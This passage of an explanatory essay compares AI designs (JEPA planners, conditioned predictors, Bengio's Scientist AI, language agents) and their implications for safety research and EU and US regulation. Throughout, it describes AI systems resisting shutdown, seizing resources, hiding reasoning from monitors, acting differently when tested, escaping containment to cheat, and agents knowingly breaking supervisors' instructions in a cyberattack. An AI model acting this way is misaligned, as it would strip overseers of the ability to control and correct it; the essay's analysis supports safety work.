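The system never has to produce the next frame itself, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. Not generating frames also makes planning faster. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), *V-JEPA 2-AC*, a robot model of this kind, takes about 16 seconds to plan an action, while a comparable planner that generates pixels takes about four minutes.

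The formula allows a useless solution, in which the encoder outputs the same numbers for every frame and prediction is perfect. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on these models has gone into preventing it. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, adds one term to the loss that pushes the representations to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The model has only 15 million weights and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Its prediction error is high when a video shows something physically impossible.

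### Results on robots

The largest test so far comes from Meta, LeCun's former employer. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (*RoboJEPA*, 2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They gave the robot a task by showing it one photograph of the finished result. The planner sampled many action sequences, kept those whose predicted outcomes were closest to the photograph, sampled new sequences similar to the ones it kept, and repeated this several times.

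The largest model was compared on a real robot arm with π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a typed instruction directly into movements.

| Model | Grasp an object | Lift it | Pick it up and place it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The comparison is loose because a photograph and a sentence convey different information, and π0.5's training data for this type of robot included few examples of the word "lift". Still, a planner with no training on these tasks succeeded at each of them some of the time. Larger models generally succeeded more often. In simulation, only models trained with at least about 10²² arithmetic operations could push an object toward a target.

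LeCun's own argument about errors building up also applies to these models. RoboJEPA predicts one step, then feeds that prediction back in to predict the next, as a language model does with tokens. When Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict only two steps ahead on their own output, smaller models often beat larger ones at reaching around an obstacle. Training on ten steps reduced the build-up of errors, and larger models then did reliably better.

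Other recent results are also encouraging. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained the representation, the world model and the choice of actions together. Success on tasks involving a lot of contact with objects rose from 28.6% for earlier JEPA planners to 89.7%, and success on long tasks rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hand-written distance to the goal with a score from the model itself. A real robot arm then completed 85 of 100 trials instead of 60, and 94 when people typed the instruction.

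Hu and colleagues' improvement complicates the safety argument, because the robot worked better without the hand-written cost, which is the part of LeCun's design that an operator can read and check. RoboJEPA does have a hand-written cost, but it consists only of the distance to the photograph, with no guardrail term. Its success rates are therefore evidence that the planning works, but not evidence about whether guardrails would hold.

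LeCun's company, AMI Labs, launched in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). VentureBeat reports that it is working with Nabla, a healthcare company that wants to simulate busy clinics and reduce the mental load on their staff. Outsiders can't easily judge AMI Labs' progress. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarises a September story about secrecy at AMI Labs and its competitors.

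### Byrnes's objection

LeCun told Newsweek, as quoted by VentureBeat, that once you give such systems goals, "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the hard part is choosing the goals. His *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) examines what LeCun's 2022 paper proposes to put in the cost module.

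The paper describes an intrinsic cost, a fixed module that computes a single number for the agent's "discomfort". The number might reflect pain, hunger (a low battery), curiosity, and pleasure in human company and other people's joy. A second module, the critic, learns to estimate future intrinsic cost. The paper says the intrinsic cost must never change through learning, to prevent a drift toward bad behaviour.

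Byrnes first argues that some of these drives would give the system reasons to act against its operators. If a robot minimises hunger and predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to get control of the charger. Removing hunger from the list wouldn't help much, because almost any goal, including designing a better solar cell, is easier to achieve with more resources and nobody able to switch the system off. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

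The drives toward kindness are supposed to outweigh such motives, but Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write them. The paper describes them in only a few phrases, so he guesses at a method. People might watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. A network would learn to reproduce the ratings, and engineers would then freeze it and install it as part of the cost.

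Such a network will make mistakes on scenes unlike the ones people rated, and a planner searching for the lowest-cost plan may choose one that the network scored too low by mistake. In the soup example, the robot could lower its "child in pain" score by closing the door so that it no longer sees the child. Byrnes imagines an AI that learns that films of happy people score well, starts editing its own films, and discovers that certain strange textures score even better. The AI then has a reason to stop anyone from turning the film off.

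More search makes this worse. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but mistakenly gets the best score from the cost function. A planner that considers ten plans has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers 100,000 has a 99.995% chance. The planner will choose a plan like this whenever it finds one. The critic's estimates of the distant future can be wrong in the same way, so errors in either learned score can lead the planner to choose a harmful plan.

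Readers of the post pointed out that the cost module would read the world model's representation rather than raw video, which might make its ratings more robust. Byrnes replied that the representation keeps changing as the system learns, while the cost is supposed to stay fixed. The numbers that meant "child in pain" in March may mean something else by June. One commenter suggested letting the top levels of the world model change so slowly that they would barely differ after five years. That would give people time to keep up, but the system would lose much of the fast learning that LeCun wants.

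### LeCun's reply

According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun expects designers to add guardrails and improve them through experience, and he compares the result to aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made very safe. He doesn't think designers have to get the whole cost function right at the first attempt. In a 2019 online debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he similarly said of instrumental convergence that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. That year, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, which evolution gave to some social animals.

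Correcting the cost function as failures appear is a reasonable approach for a kitchen robot. If the robot closes the door on a crying child, someone will notice, and engineers can add a cost for losing sight of her. But the comparison with aircraft depends on failures being visible and survivable, and a planner has no reason to make its failures visible unless its cost function rewards that. Instrumental convergence also requires only a goal and a planner good enough to predict that being switched off would interfere with that goal, not a drive to dominate.

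LeCun's design supplies what he says language models lack, an objective that operators can find, read and replace. But people who fear an AI takeover have worried for decades about systems that reliably minimise an explicit cost. The design guarantees only that the system will pick the lowest-cost plan it has found, according to its own predictions and cost functions. Whether that plan is good for the people around it depends on the world model and the cost functions, both of which are at least partly learned in training.

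### Asking a predictor for useful text

In February 2026, LeCun wrote that language models are unsafe "precisely because they don't have any objectives", and that his recommendation was the opposite of Bengio's. Bengio and several others think a system without objectives is the safer starting point. A pure predictor isn't trying to bring anything about, so it has no reason to resist being switched off.

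*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) describes how people might use a predictive model. It starts from a view close to janus's, that a pre-trained model predicts what text the world would produce. The user supplies the beginning of a document that a very able expert might write, such as the title and abstract of a paper that solves an open problem in AI safety, and the model predicts the rest. The user gets the benefit of the expert's work, and only the imagined expert has pursued a goal.

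The trouble is that the model has to guess who wrote the document, and it might guess an AI. Suppose it assigns a 5% prior probability to an AI author, and an AI is 20 times as likely as a human to write a solution this good. The probability of an AI author is then

(0.05 × 20) / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1) = 51%

If some of those imagined AIs are misaligned, the model may predict what a misaligned AI would write, including advice meant to mislead readers. This becomes more likely as users ask for better text. The problem has been less hypothetical since the proofs of 2026, because a brilliant proof may now well have an AI author.

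Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts that make the model more likely to predict text written by a human, for example by describing a world in which AI progress stopped. Such a prompt fails if the model assigns a high probability to the setting being faked. They expect the approach to be safest for work that skilled people could plausibly have done themselves, which limits its usefulness.

Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose a model publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the figure is above 50%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. If it is below 50%, the bank fails 5% of the time. Forecasts of 99% and 5% are both accurate, but the first has a lower average log loss (0.056 versus 0.199). If developers train the model on what happens after it publishes, they therefore reward the 99% forecast, which makes the bank much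 more likely to fail.

This incentive arises when developers train the model on events that its own predictions have influenced, but not when they pre-train it on existing text. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed hiding a random share of the predictions from everyone and scoring the model only on those. The bank's customers can't react to a forecast they never see. But the model then learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which may be poor guidance for people who do read it.

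### Scientist AI

Bengio's design is meant to avoid imitating authors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. It proposes a system called "Scientist AI" that would have as much intelligence as possible and as little as possible of the other two.

One part of Scientist AI would generate theories that could explain the available data, with a probability for each. The other would answer questions by weighing those theories. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as something a person wrote, perhaps for a reason, rather than as a fact or a style to copy. For example, it would treat a press release that calls a drug safe as evidence about the company, and would estimate separately whether the drug is safe.

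Bengio wants to use such a system to check the actions of ordinary agents. Suppose a cleaning agent proposes to mix two fluids. One theory, with a probability of 95%, puts the chance of toxic gas at 0.01%, and another, with a probability of 5%, puts it at 40%. The weighted average is about 2%. If the limit is 3%, a guardrail that uses the average allows the mixture. A more cautious guardrail uses the highest risk given by any plausible theory, which is 40%, so it blocks the mixture.

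*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical basis for the cautious version. If the true theory is on the list, the chance that its probability ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. Suppose its probability starts at 10% and δ is 1%. Then there is at least a 99% chance that it never falls below 0.1%, however much data arrives. A guardrail that checks every theory with a probability of at least 0.1% will therefore almost certainly check the true one and not underestimate the risk.

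The result assumes that the true theory is on the list, that designers have some idea of its starting probability, and that the system calculates the probabilities exactly. A large neural network could only approximate them. Checking so many theories may also block much harmless work, since one of them will often predict a disaster. Someone still has to define "harm", so part of Byrnes's objection applies here too.

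Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to develop the idea. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the honest AI as something researchers were still building. By then the need for a check on agents was easier to see. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that September, describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

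The usual objection is that a predictor becomes an agent as soon as someone puts it in a loop. A user could ask Scientist AI which command is most likely to double a company's profits, run that command, report the result and ask again. Scientist AI might answer honestly each time, but the loop as a whole selects actions for their effect on profit. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people will have strong commercial reasons to do this, because a system that acts is usually more useful than one that only advises.

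Using the predictor as a guardrail partly answers the objection, because the predictor then only approves or blocks what another system proposes. But if developers train that other system to get its plans approved, it will learn which harmful plans the guardrail fails to block. Scientist AI can stay free of goals only if its operators choose not to give it any, so the architecture alone doesn't ensure control.

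### Goals in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defended a much more familiar design in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). Their main example was a simulated town whose 25 characters ran on a language model. Each character's memories, aims and plans were stored in a file as ordinary sentences, which the language model used to generate the character's next action.

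Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with agents that learn their goals from rewards. In a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a video game learned to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. A language agent can have the goal "get the coin" written in its file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this avoids both rewards that describe the wrong thing and training that instils the wrong goal, and that people can read the agent's plans before it acts.

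Giving an agent its goal in language has an advantage over using a numerical cost function. Someone who tells a language agent to bring the soup without hurting anybody doesn't have to add that it shouldn't close the door on a crying child. The model's training text includes enough about children for it to identify that as wrong.

The weakest premise is that the written goal controls the agent. In the maze experiments, a small model kept going after keys that its instructions gave it no reason to collect, and within three steps Claude Mythos 5 was mostly ignoring a reminder about limits. The written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of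 the time.

The premise was more plausible in 2023, when agents mostly ran on models with little reinforcement learning on long tasks. Developers now use much more of it, which brings back the risk of learned goals that the argument was meant to avoid. Reading an agent's text is still useful, since it helped Anthropic work out what had gone wrong with Mythos 5.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What people have built |
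|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-driven AI | The planner picks the cheapest plan it has found, by its own predictions and costs | The world model is accurate, and the costs stay right under heavy search | Planners for robot arms and simulations |
| Conditioning a predictor | Nothing formal, though pre-training doesn't reward steering events | Training produces a pure predictor, and the prompt points to a trustworthy author | Base models, which can already continue such documents |
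| Scientist AI | In theory, a guardrail that rarely underestimates harm | The true theory is on the list, the calculations are close to exact, and people have defined harm well | Mathematical results and a system under construction |
| Language agents | People can read the stated goals and plans | The text controls what the agent does | Agents in everyday use |

The designs with the strongest guarantees hardly exist yet. Language agents are already useful to many people, but nothing in their structure forces them to follow their written goals. LeCun's and Bengio's designs offer stronger guarantees about what happens inside the system, but whether those guarantees hold in the outside world depends on a learned model that might be wrong.

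The designs could also work together. An agent with goals stated in plain language could propose an action, a JEPA world model could predict its effects, and a cautious predictor could approve or block the action. This would help most if the parts made different mistakes, which is hard to arrange when they learn from much of the same data.

Byrnes's objection to LeCun's design can be tested on a small scale now, because Zholus and colleagues have released their models and robot code. Researchers could add a learned guardrail objective, let the planner consider a hundred times as many plans, and count how often the robot does what the guardrail was meant to prevent. If violations became more common as the search grew, that would mean better planning made the robot less safe.

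## What each answer implies for safety planning

Safety research takes years, so planners have to start before anyone knows which kind of system will reach general intelligence. Language models may reach it through scaling alone, or they may need substantial additions, such as heavy reinforcement learning, long-term memory or weights that keep changing after release. It may also require a different design, as LeCun expects. Today's leading systems already have some of the additions, so pure scaling is the least realistic of these possibilities, but also the easiest to plan for.

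### How much warning there would be

If scaling alone were enough to produce general intelligence, outsiders would probably see it coming. Each step in the scaling table took about a hundred times more computing power than the one before, so a developer would first have to build enormous data centres. Each new model would also be a larger version of one that researchers had already studied, though its performance on particular tasks could still improve suddenly.

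Additions give safety planners less warning. If task lengths kept doubling as fast as they did in 2026, agents would go from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working year in about 20 months. But an addition can be software that someone writes in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, the program that runs its tools, stores its notes and retries failed steps. A model can therefore become more capable months after its safety tests, with no change to its weights.

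General intelligence might arrive with the least warning if it comes from a new design. Steven Byrnes expects at most two years between when such a design seems irrelevant to general intelligence and when it far surpasses people.

### Which safety work would carry over

| Safety work | If scaling is enough | If additions are needed | If a new design is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Keeps its methods and most of its findings | Must also look for aims that came from rewards | Keeps some methods but loses most findings |
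| Evaluation | Stays useful | Needs longer tasks, and new tests after each addition | Stays useful if developers test often |
| Written standards | Models can learn from them directly | Rewards may outweigh them | Guide the designers, but may teach the system nothing |
| Readable reasoning | Available when the model writes out its steps | Training may make it unreadable | May not exist |

Marks and colleagues expect researchers to still be able to audit networks from the inside if the persona account holds. Dangerous behaviour would then come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and a network would represent a deceptive assistant much as it represents a deceptive person in a novel. Researchers could use the many examples of deceptive people in the training text to find that representation, then monitor it while the model runs. They would have no such examples for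 a network that never learned from human text. They could still train probes on it, but they would have to work out from scratch what its internal patterns meant.

Written standards for an AI's behaviour also depend on the AI learning from text. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another study, adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. A robot planner that learns from video would get nothing from written standards unless engineers turned them into an objective function.

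Readable reasoning is the most fragile. Marks and colleagues don't know whether a model treats its chain of thought as what the assistant character is thinking or only as a step in a calculation. In the first case, they expect it to stay legible. In the second, training might turn it into a code that raises scores but that no monitor can follow.

Some precautions, including secure sandboxes, reliable off switches and prompt reports of accidents, don't depend on the AI's design. Even Byrnes, who expects a completely different kind of AI, wants people to work out test procedures for sandboxes now.

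### "No goals, so no danger"

The premise is roughly true of base models, but companies mostly sell assistants and agents. These get goals from prompts, personas and training, and each source needs its own precaution.

Anyone can put a goal in a prompt. If one user in a million typed a seriously harmful one, a service with a billion users would receive a thousand of them. Using a model with no aims of its own would not reduce this risk, so the company running the service has to limit what the model may do and for whom.

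Personas come largely from the training text, so developers can shape them by changing that text. Anthropic has trained models on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Small choices may matter too. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to claim it doesn't know its confidential instructions would make the assistant more willing to lie in general, while training it to say it can't share them would not.

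Goals that come from rewards are the hardest to anticipate, so developers need to look for ways a model could earn reward by cheating before training starts. Someone who concluded that language models are safe because they have no goals would skip precautions like this.

### "Not general, so no hurry"

A system doesn't have to be general to do serious harm. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The attack required them to be good at hacking, but not at physical tasks such as clearing a dinner table.

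Byrnes gives a different reason to hurry. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he agrees with LeCun that language models will never reach the highest level of intelligence, but he thinks this makes the situation more dangerous.

1. The human brain proves that a much better learning method exists. One brain design, without modification, invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes thinks this ability has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet.

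2. A machine with that core would need little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train one to human level, although he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips.

3. Most of the work would come before anyone was impressed. Language models become useful quickly by imitating people, but Byrnes thinks imitation then holds them near what people already know. A system that learns without imitation has to climb the whole way by itself. It would look unimpressive for years, and then the method that had brought it to human level would take it further.

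4. So the remaining gap would be small. Byrnes puts it at up to 30 person-years of research, which is 15 people working for two years. A single training run might even cross it.

5. The result would be harder to align. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that without a conceptual breakthrough such an AI would scheme against people and not be even slightly nice.

If this is right, safety researchers would have almost no chance to practise on a weaker version. Test results would also go out of date quickly, because the system would keep learning. A system that failed a hacking test in March might learn to hack by June.

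The weakest step is the estimate of computing power, which is based on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes. If the system needed ten thousand times more computing power than he estimates, only large organisations could build it, and governments would have a much better chance of noticing it. Byrnes also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake.

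Byrnes wrote that language models would remain "a mundane productivity enhancer", in the same category as programming software, and would not become autonomous researchers. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is hard to reconcile with that prediction. Better language models could also leave less warning before the new system arrives. A thousand agents, each doing the work of one researcher, would finish 30 person-years of work in 11 days if it divided perfectly. The same agents could help with safety research, though Byrnes expects inventing the new system to be much easier than aligning it.

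Byrnes guesses that the new design will arrive 5 to 25 years from 2025. In an earlier post, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he argued that even people who expect language models to level off can't rule out transformative AI within 10 or 20 years, because that is long enough for someone to invent a technique and refine it. People who find his scenario unlikely can still accept this point. The argument for urgency is strongest for work that takes a long time, such as developing basic theory and building secure test facilities. It is weaker for detailed studies of an unknown design, which may turn out to be useless.

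### "Not controllable, so don't build on it"

LeCun wants to replace language models because they give their operators no guarantee of control. But that flaw doesn't show that the planner he proposes would be safer, and it would still depend on learned parts that might be wrong.

Suppose a hospital's current agent makes a dangerous error in one case in 10,000, and a supplier offers a new kind of agent whose error rate nobody has measured. The hospital might eventually be right to switch, but the old agent's errors aren't evidence about the new one. Language models also have years of incident reports, probes and published standards, and a new design would start with almost none.

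Byrnes thinks the inference is already doing harm. He says almost every researcher he can think of who is trying to surpass language models presents the work as a contribution to safety, using words such as "controllability" and "robustness". When campaigners complain about language models, these researchers can agree and offer their own designs as the answer. He thinks they are mostly sincere but mistaken, and that inventing the next kind of AI is part of the problem.

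Researchers' existing knowledge of language models would be little reason to keep using them if control got steadily worse as the models grew more capable. A sensible way to compare the two designs is to run small versions of both through the same tests of whether they stay within limits and can be corrected, before either is powerful enough for a failure to be disastrous. But if Byrnes is right that general intelligence would arrive suddenly, researchers might learn very little about the large version from a small one.

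### Planning for accidents or for a steady aim

A safety plan also depends on whether systems fail independently or together. Suppose a hotel chain runs 1,000 copies of a booking agent, and each copy fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent accidents, about ten copies fail on a typical day, and the staff can correct their bookings by hand. If the failures come from an aim that all the copies share, they might all work for 99 days and fail together on the hundredth. The average is still ten failures a day, but the chain has to be able to run its hotels without any agents.

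The same difference affects most other precautions. When failures are accidents, a large sample of ordinary cases gives a good forecast, several copies of the model can vote, and a monitor that misses 1% of bad actions misses a roughly random 1%. An agent with a steady aim might behave well whenever it recognised a test, its copies might all vote the same way, and it might look for the 1% that the monitor misses. Training on past failures usually makes accidents rarer, but it could teach a model with a hidden aim to hide it better.

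Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent over longer tasks. They conclude that developers should work harder to prevent unpredictable accidents, not only defend against coherent malicious behaviour. They also give more weight to research on reward hacking (cheating to earn a higher score), which can produce consistent failures without any hidden scheme.

The 2026 incidents don't fit neatly as either accidents or the result of hidden aims. The Claude models kept working toward their assigned target after passing its limits, so they weren't acting at random, but they weren't pursuing a secret aim either. Backups and spending limits would help against both accidents and this kind of persistence. Guarding against hidden aims also requires work on the inside of the network, which is slower and much harder to obtain.

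### When to divide effort

Suppose a foundation can pay 90 researchers. It thinks there is a 20% chance that scaling is enough, a 50% chance that language models need additions and a 30% chance that general intelligence needs a new design. Each entry in the table is the percentage chance that safety work is good enough when it is needed. All these numbers are invented.

| Plan | Scaling is enough (20%) | Additions are needed (50%) | A new design is needed (30%) | Weighted average |
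|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 study larger base models | 80 | 40 | 10 | 39 |
| All 90 study agents trained with reinforcement learning | 60 | 80 | 10 | 55 |
| All 90 prepare for a new design | 10 | 10 | 60 | 25 |
| 60 study agents and 30 prepare for a new design | 50 | 70 | 40 | 57 |

Dividing the researchers gives an overall chance of success two percentage points higher than assigning them all to the best single problem. Moving 30 of them off agents lowers the chance by only 10 points in the two scenarios where language models succeed, because 60 people are already working on that problem. It raises the chance by 30 points in the scenario that needs a new design, which nobody was working on before.

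This depends on diminishing returns. If every researcher added the same amount, the divided plan would score 45 (two thirds of 55 plus one third of 25), and betting everything on agents would be better. A divided plan can beat the best single bet only if returns diminish or combining the work brings some benefit.

With the payoffs in the table, the divided plan's lead over the agents plan is

lead = 30q − 10(1 − q)

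where q is the probability that a new design is needed. The lead disappears when q is 25%. Above about 73%, preparing only for a new design becomes the best plan (if the other two probabilities keep their ratio). Between those values, dividing wins.

The result depends most on q. Raising q by a tenth, from 30% to 33%, adds 1.2 points to the lead. Raising the benefit from the 30 people working on a new design by a tenth adds 0.9 points, and raising the loss from moving them off agents by a tenth removes 0.7. Someone who reads the 2026 proofs as a sign that language models will succeed, and puts q at 10%, should keep everyone on agents, while someone half convinced by Byrnes should divide people between agents and a new design.

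A real foundation also has to consider what everyone else is doing. Byrnes says the vast majority of alignment researchers already focus on language models. If so, a small foundation might do best to put all its money into preparing for a new design, because the field's total effort would then be split between the two.

### Rules that count computing power

Laws can also be based on one of these possibilities, as the European Union's AI Act is on the assumption that scale drives ability. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that mark it as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

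The Act's training-compute threshold works less well when a model's ability comes from additions to next-token prediction. Operations spent on reinforcement learning count toward the total, but a better harness (the software around the model) involves no training, so a model could stay below the threshold while completing much longer tasks. The Act partly allows for this, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

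Critics also say the threshold is out of date. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision together with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold by itself. As of April 2026 it hadn't committed to doing so, and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

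Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An amendment that took effect a week earlier gave organisations more time to meet the rules for high-risk uses of AI. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that it didn't delay the duties on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, says that the whole Act will take full effect in 2028. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

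### Rules that ban abilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill's official summary sets no computing threshold, and the definition would apply equally to a language model, a JEPA planner or a design not yet invented.

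The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The agency would monitor leading systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around a shutdown command. People who tried to evade the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the corporate death penalty.

The definition is harder to apply because it covers every design. Somebody has to decide what counts as a broad range of tasks, and researchers already disagree about whether current systems qualify as general. Reason's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* argues that the ban would apply to systems people already use.

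Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026. MeriTalk reported that Sanders had introduced it, but the press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), called it "forthcoming legislation". It had not become law by early December. According to the Reason article, in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

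Both kinds of rule would struggle with Byrnes's scenario. He expects the new design to need a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022. If the baseline is GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the new design would need 2 × 10²², which is 500 times below the European threshold. The American ban would cover the finished system, but inspectors would have to find a few ordinary chips belonging to one of the tens of thousands of groups that he estimates could build it.
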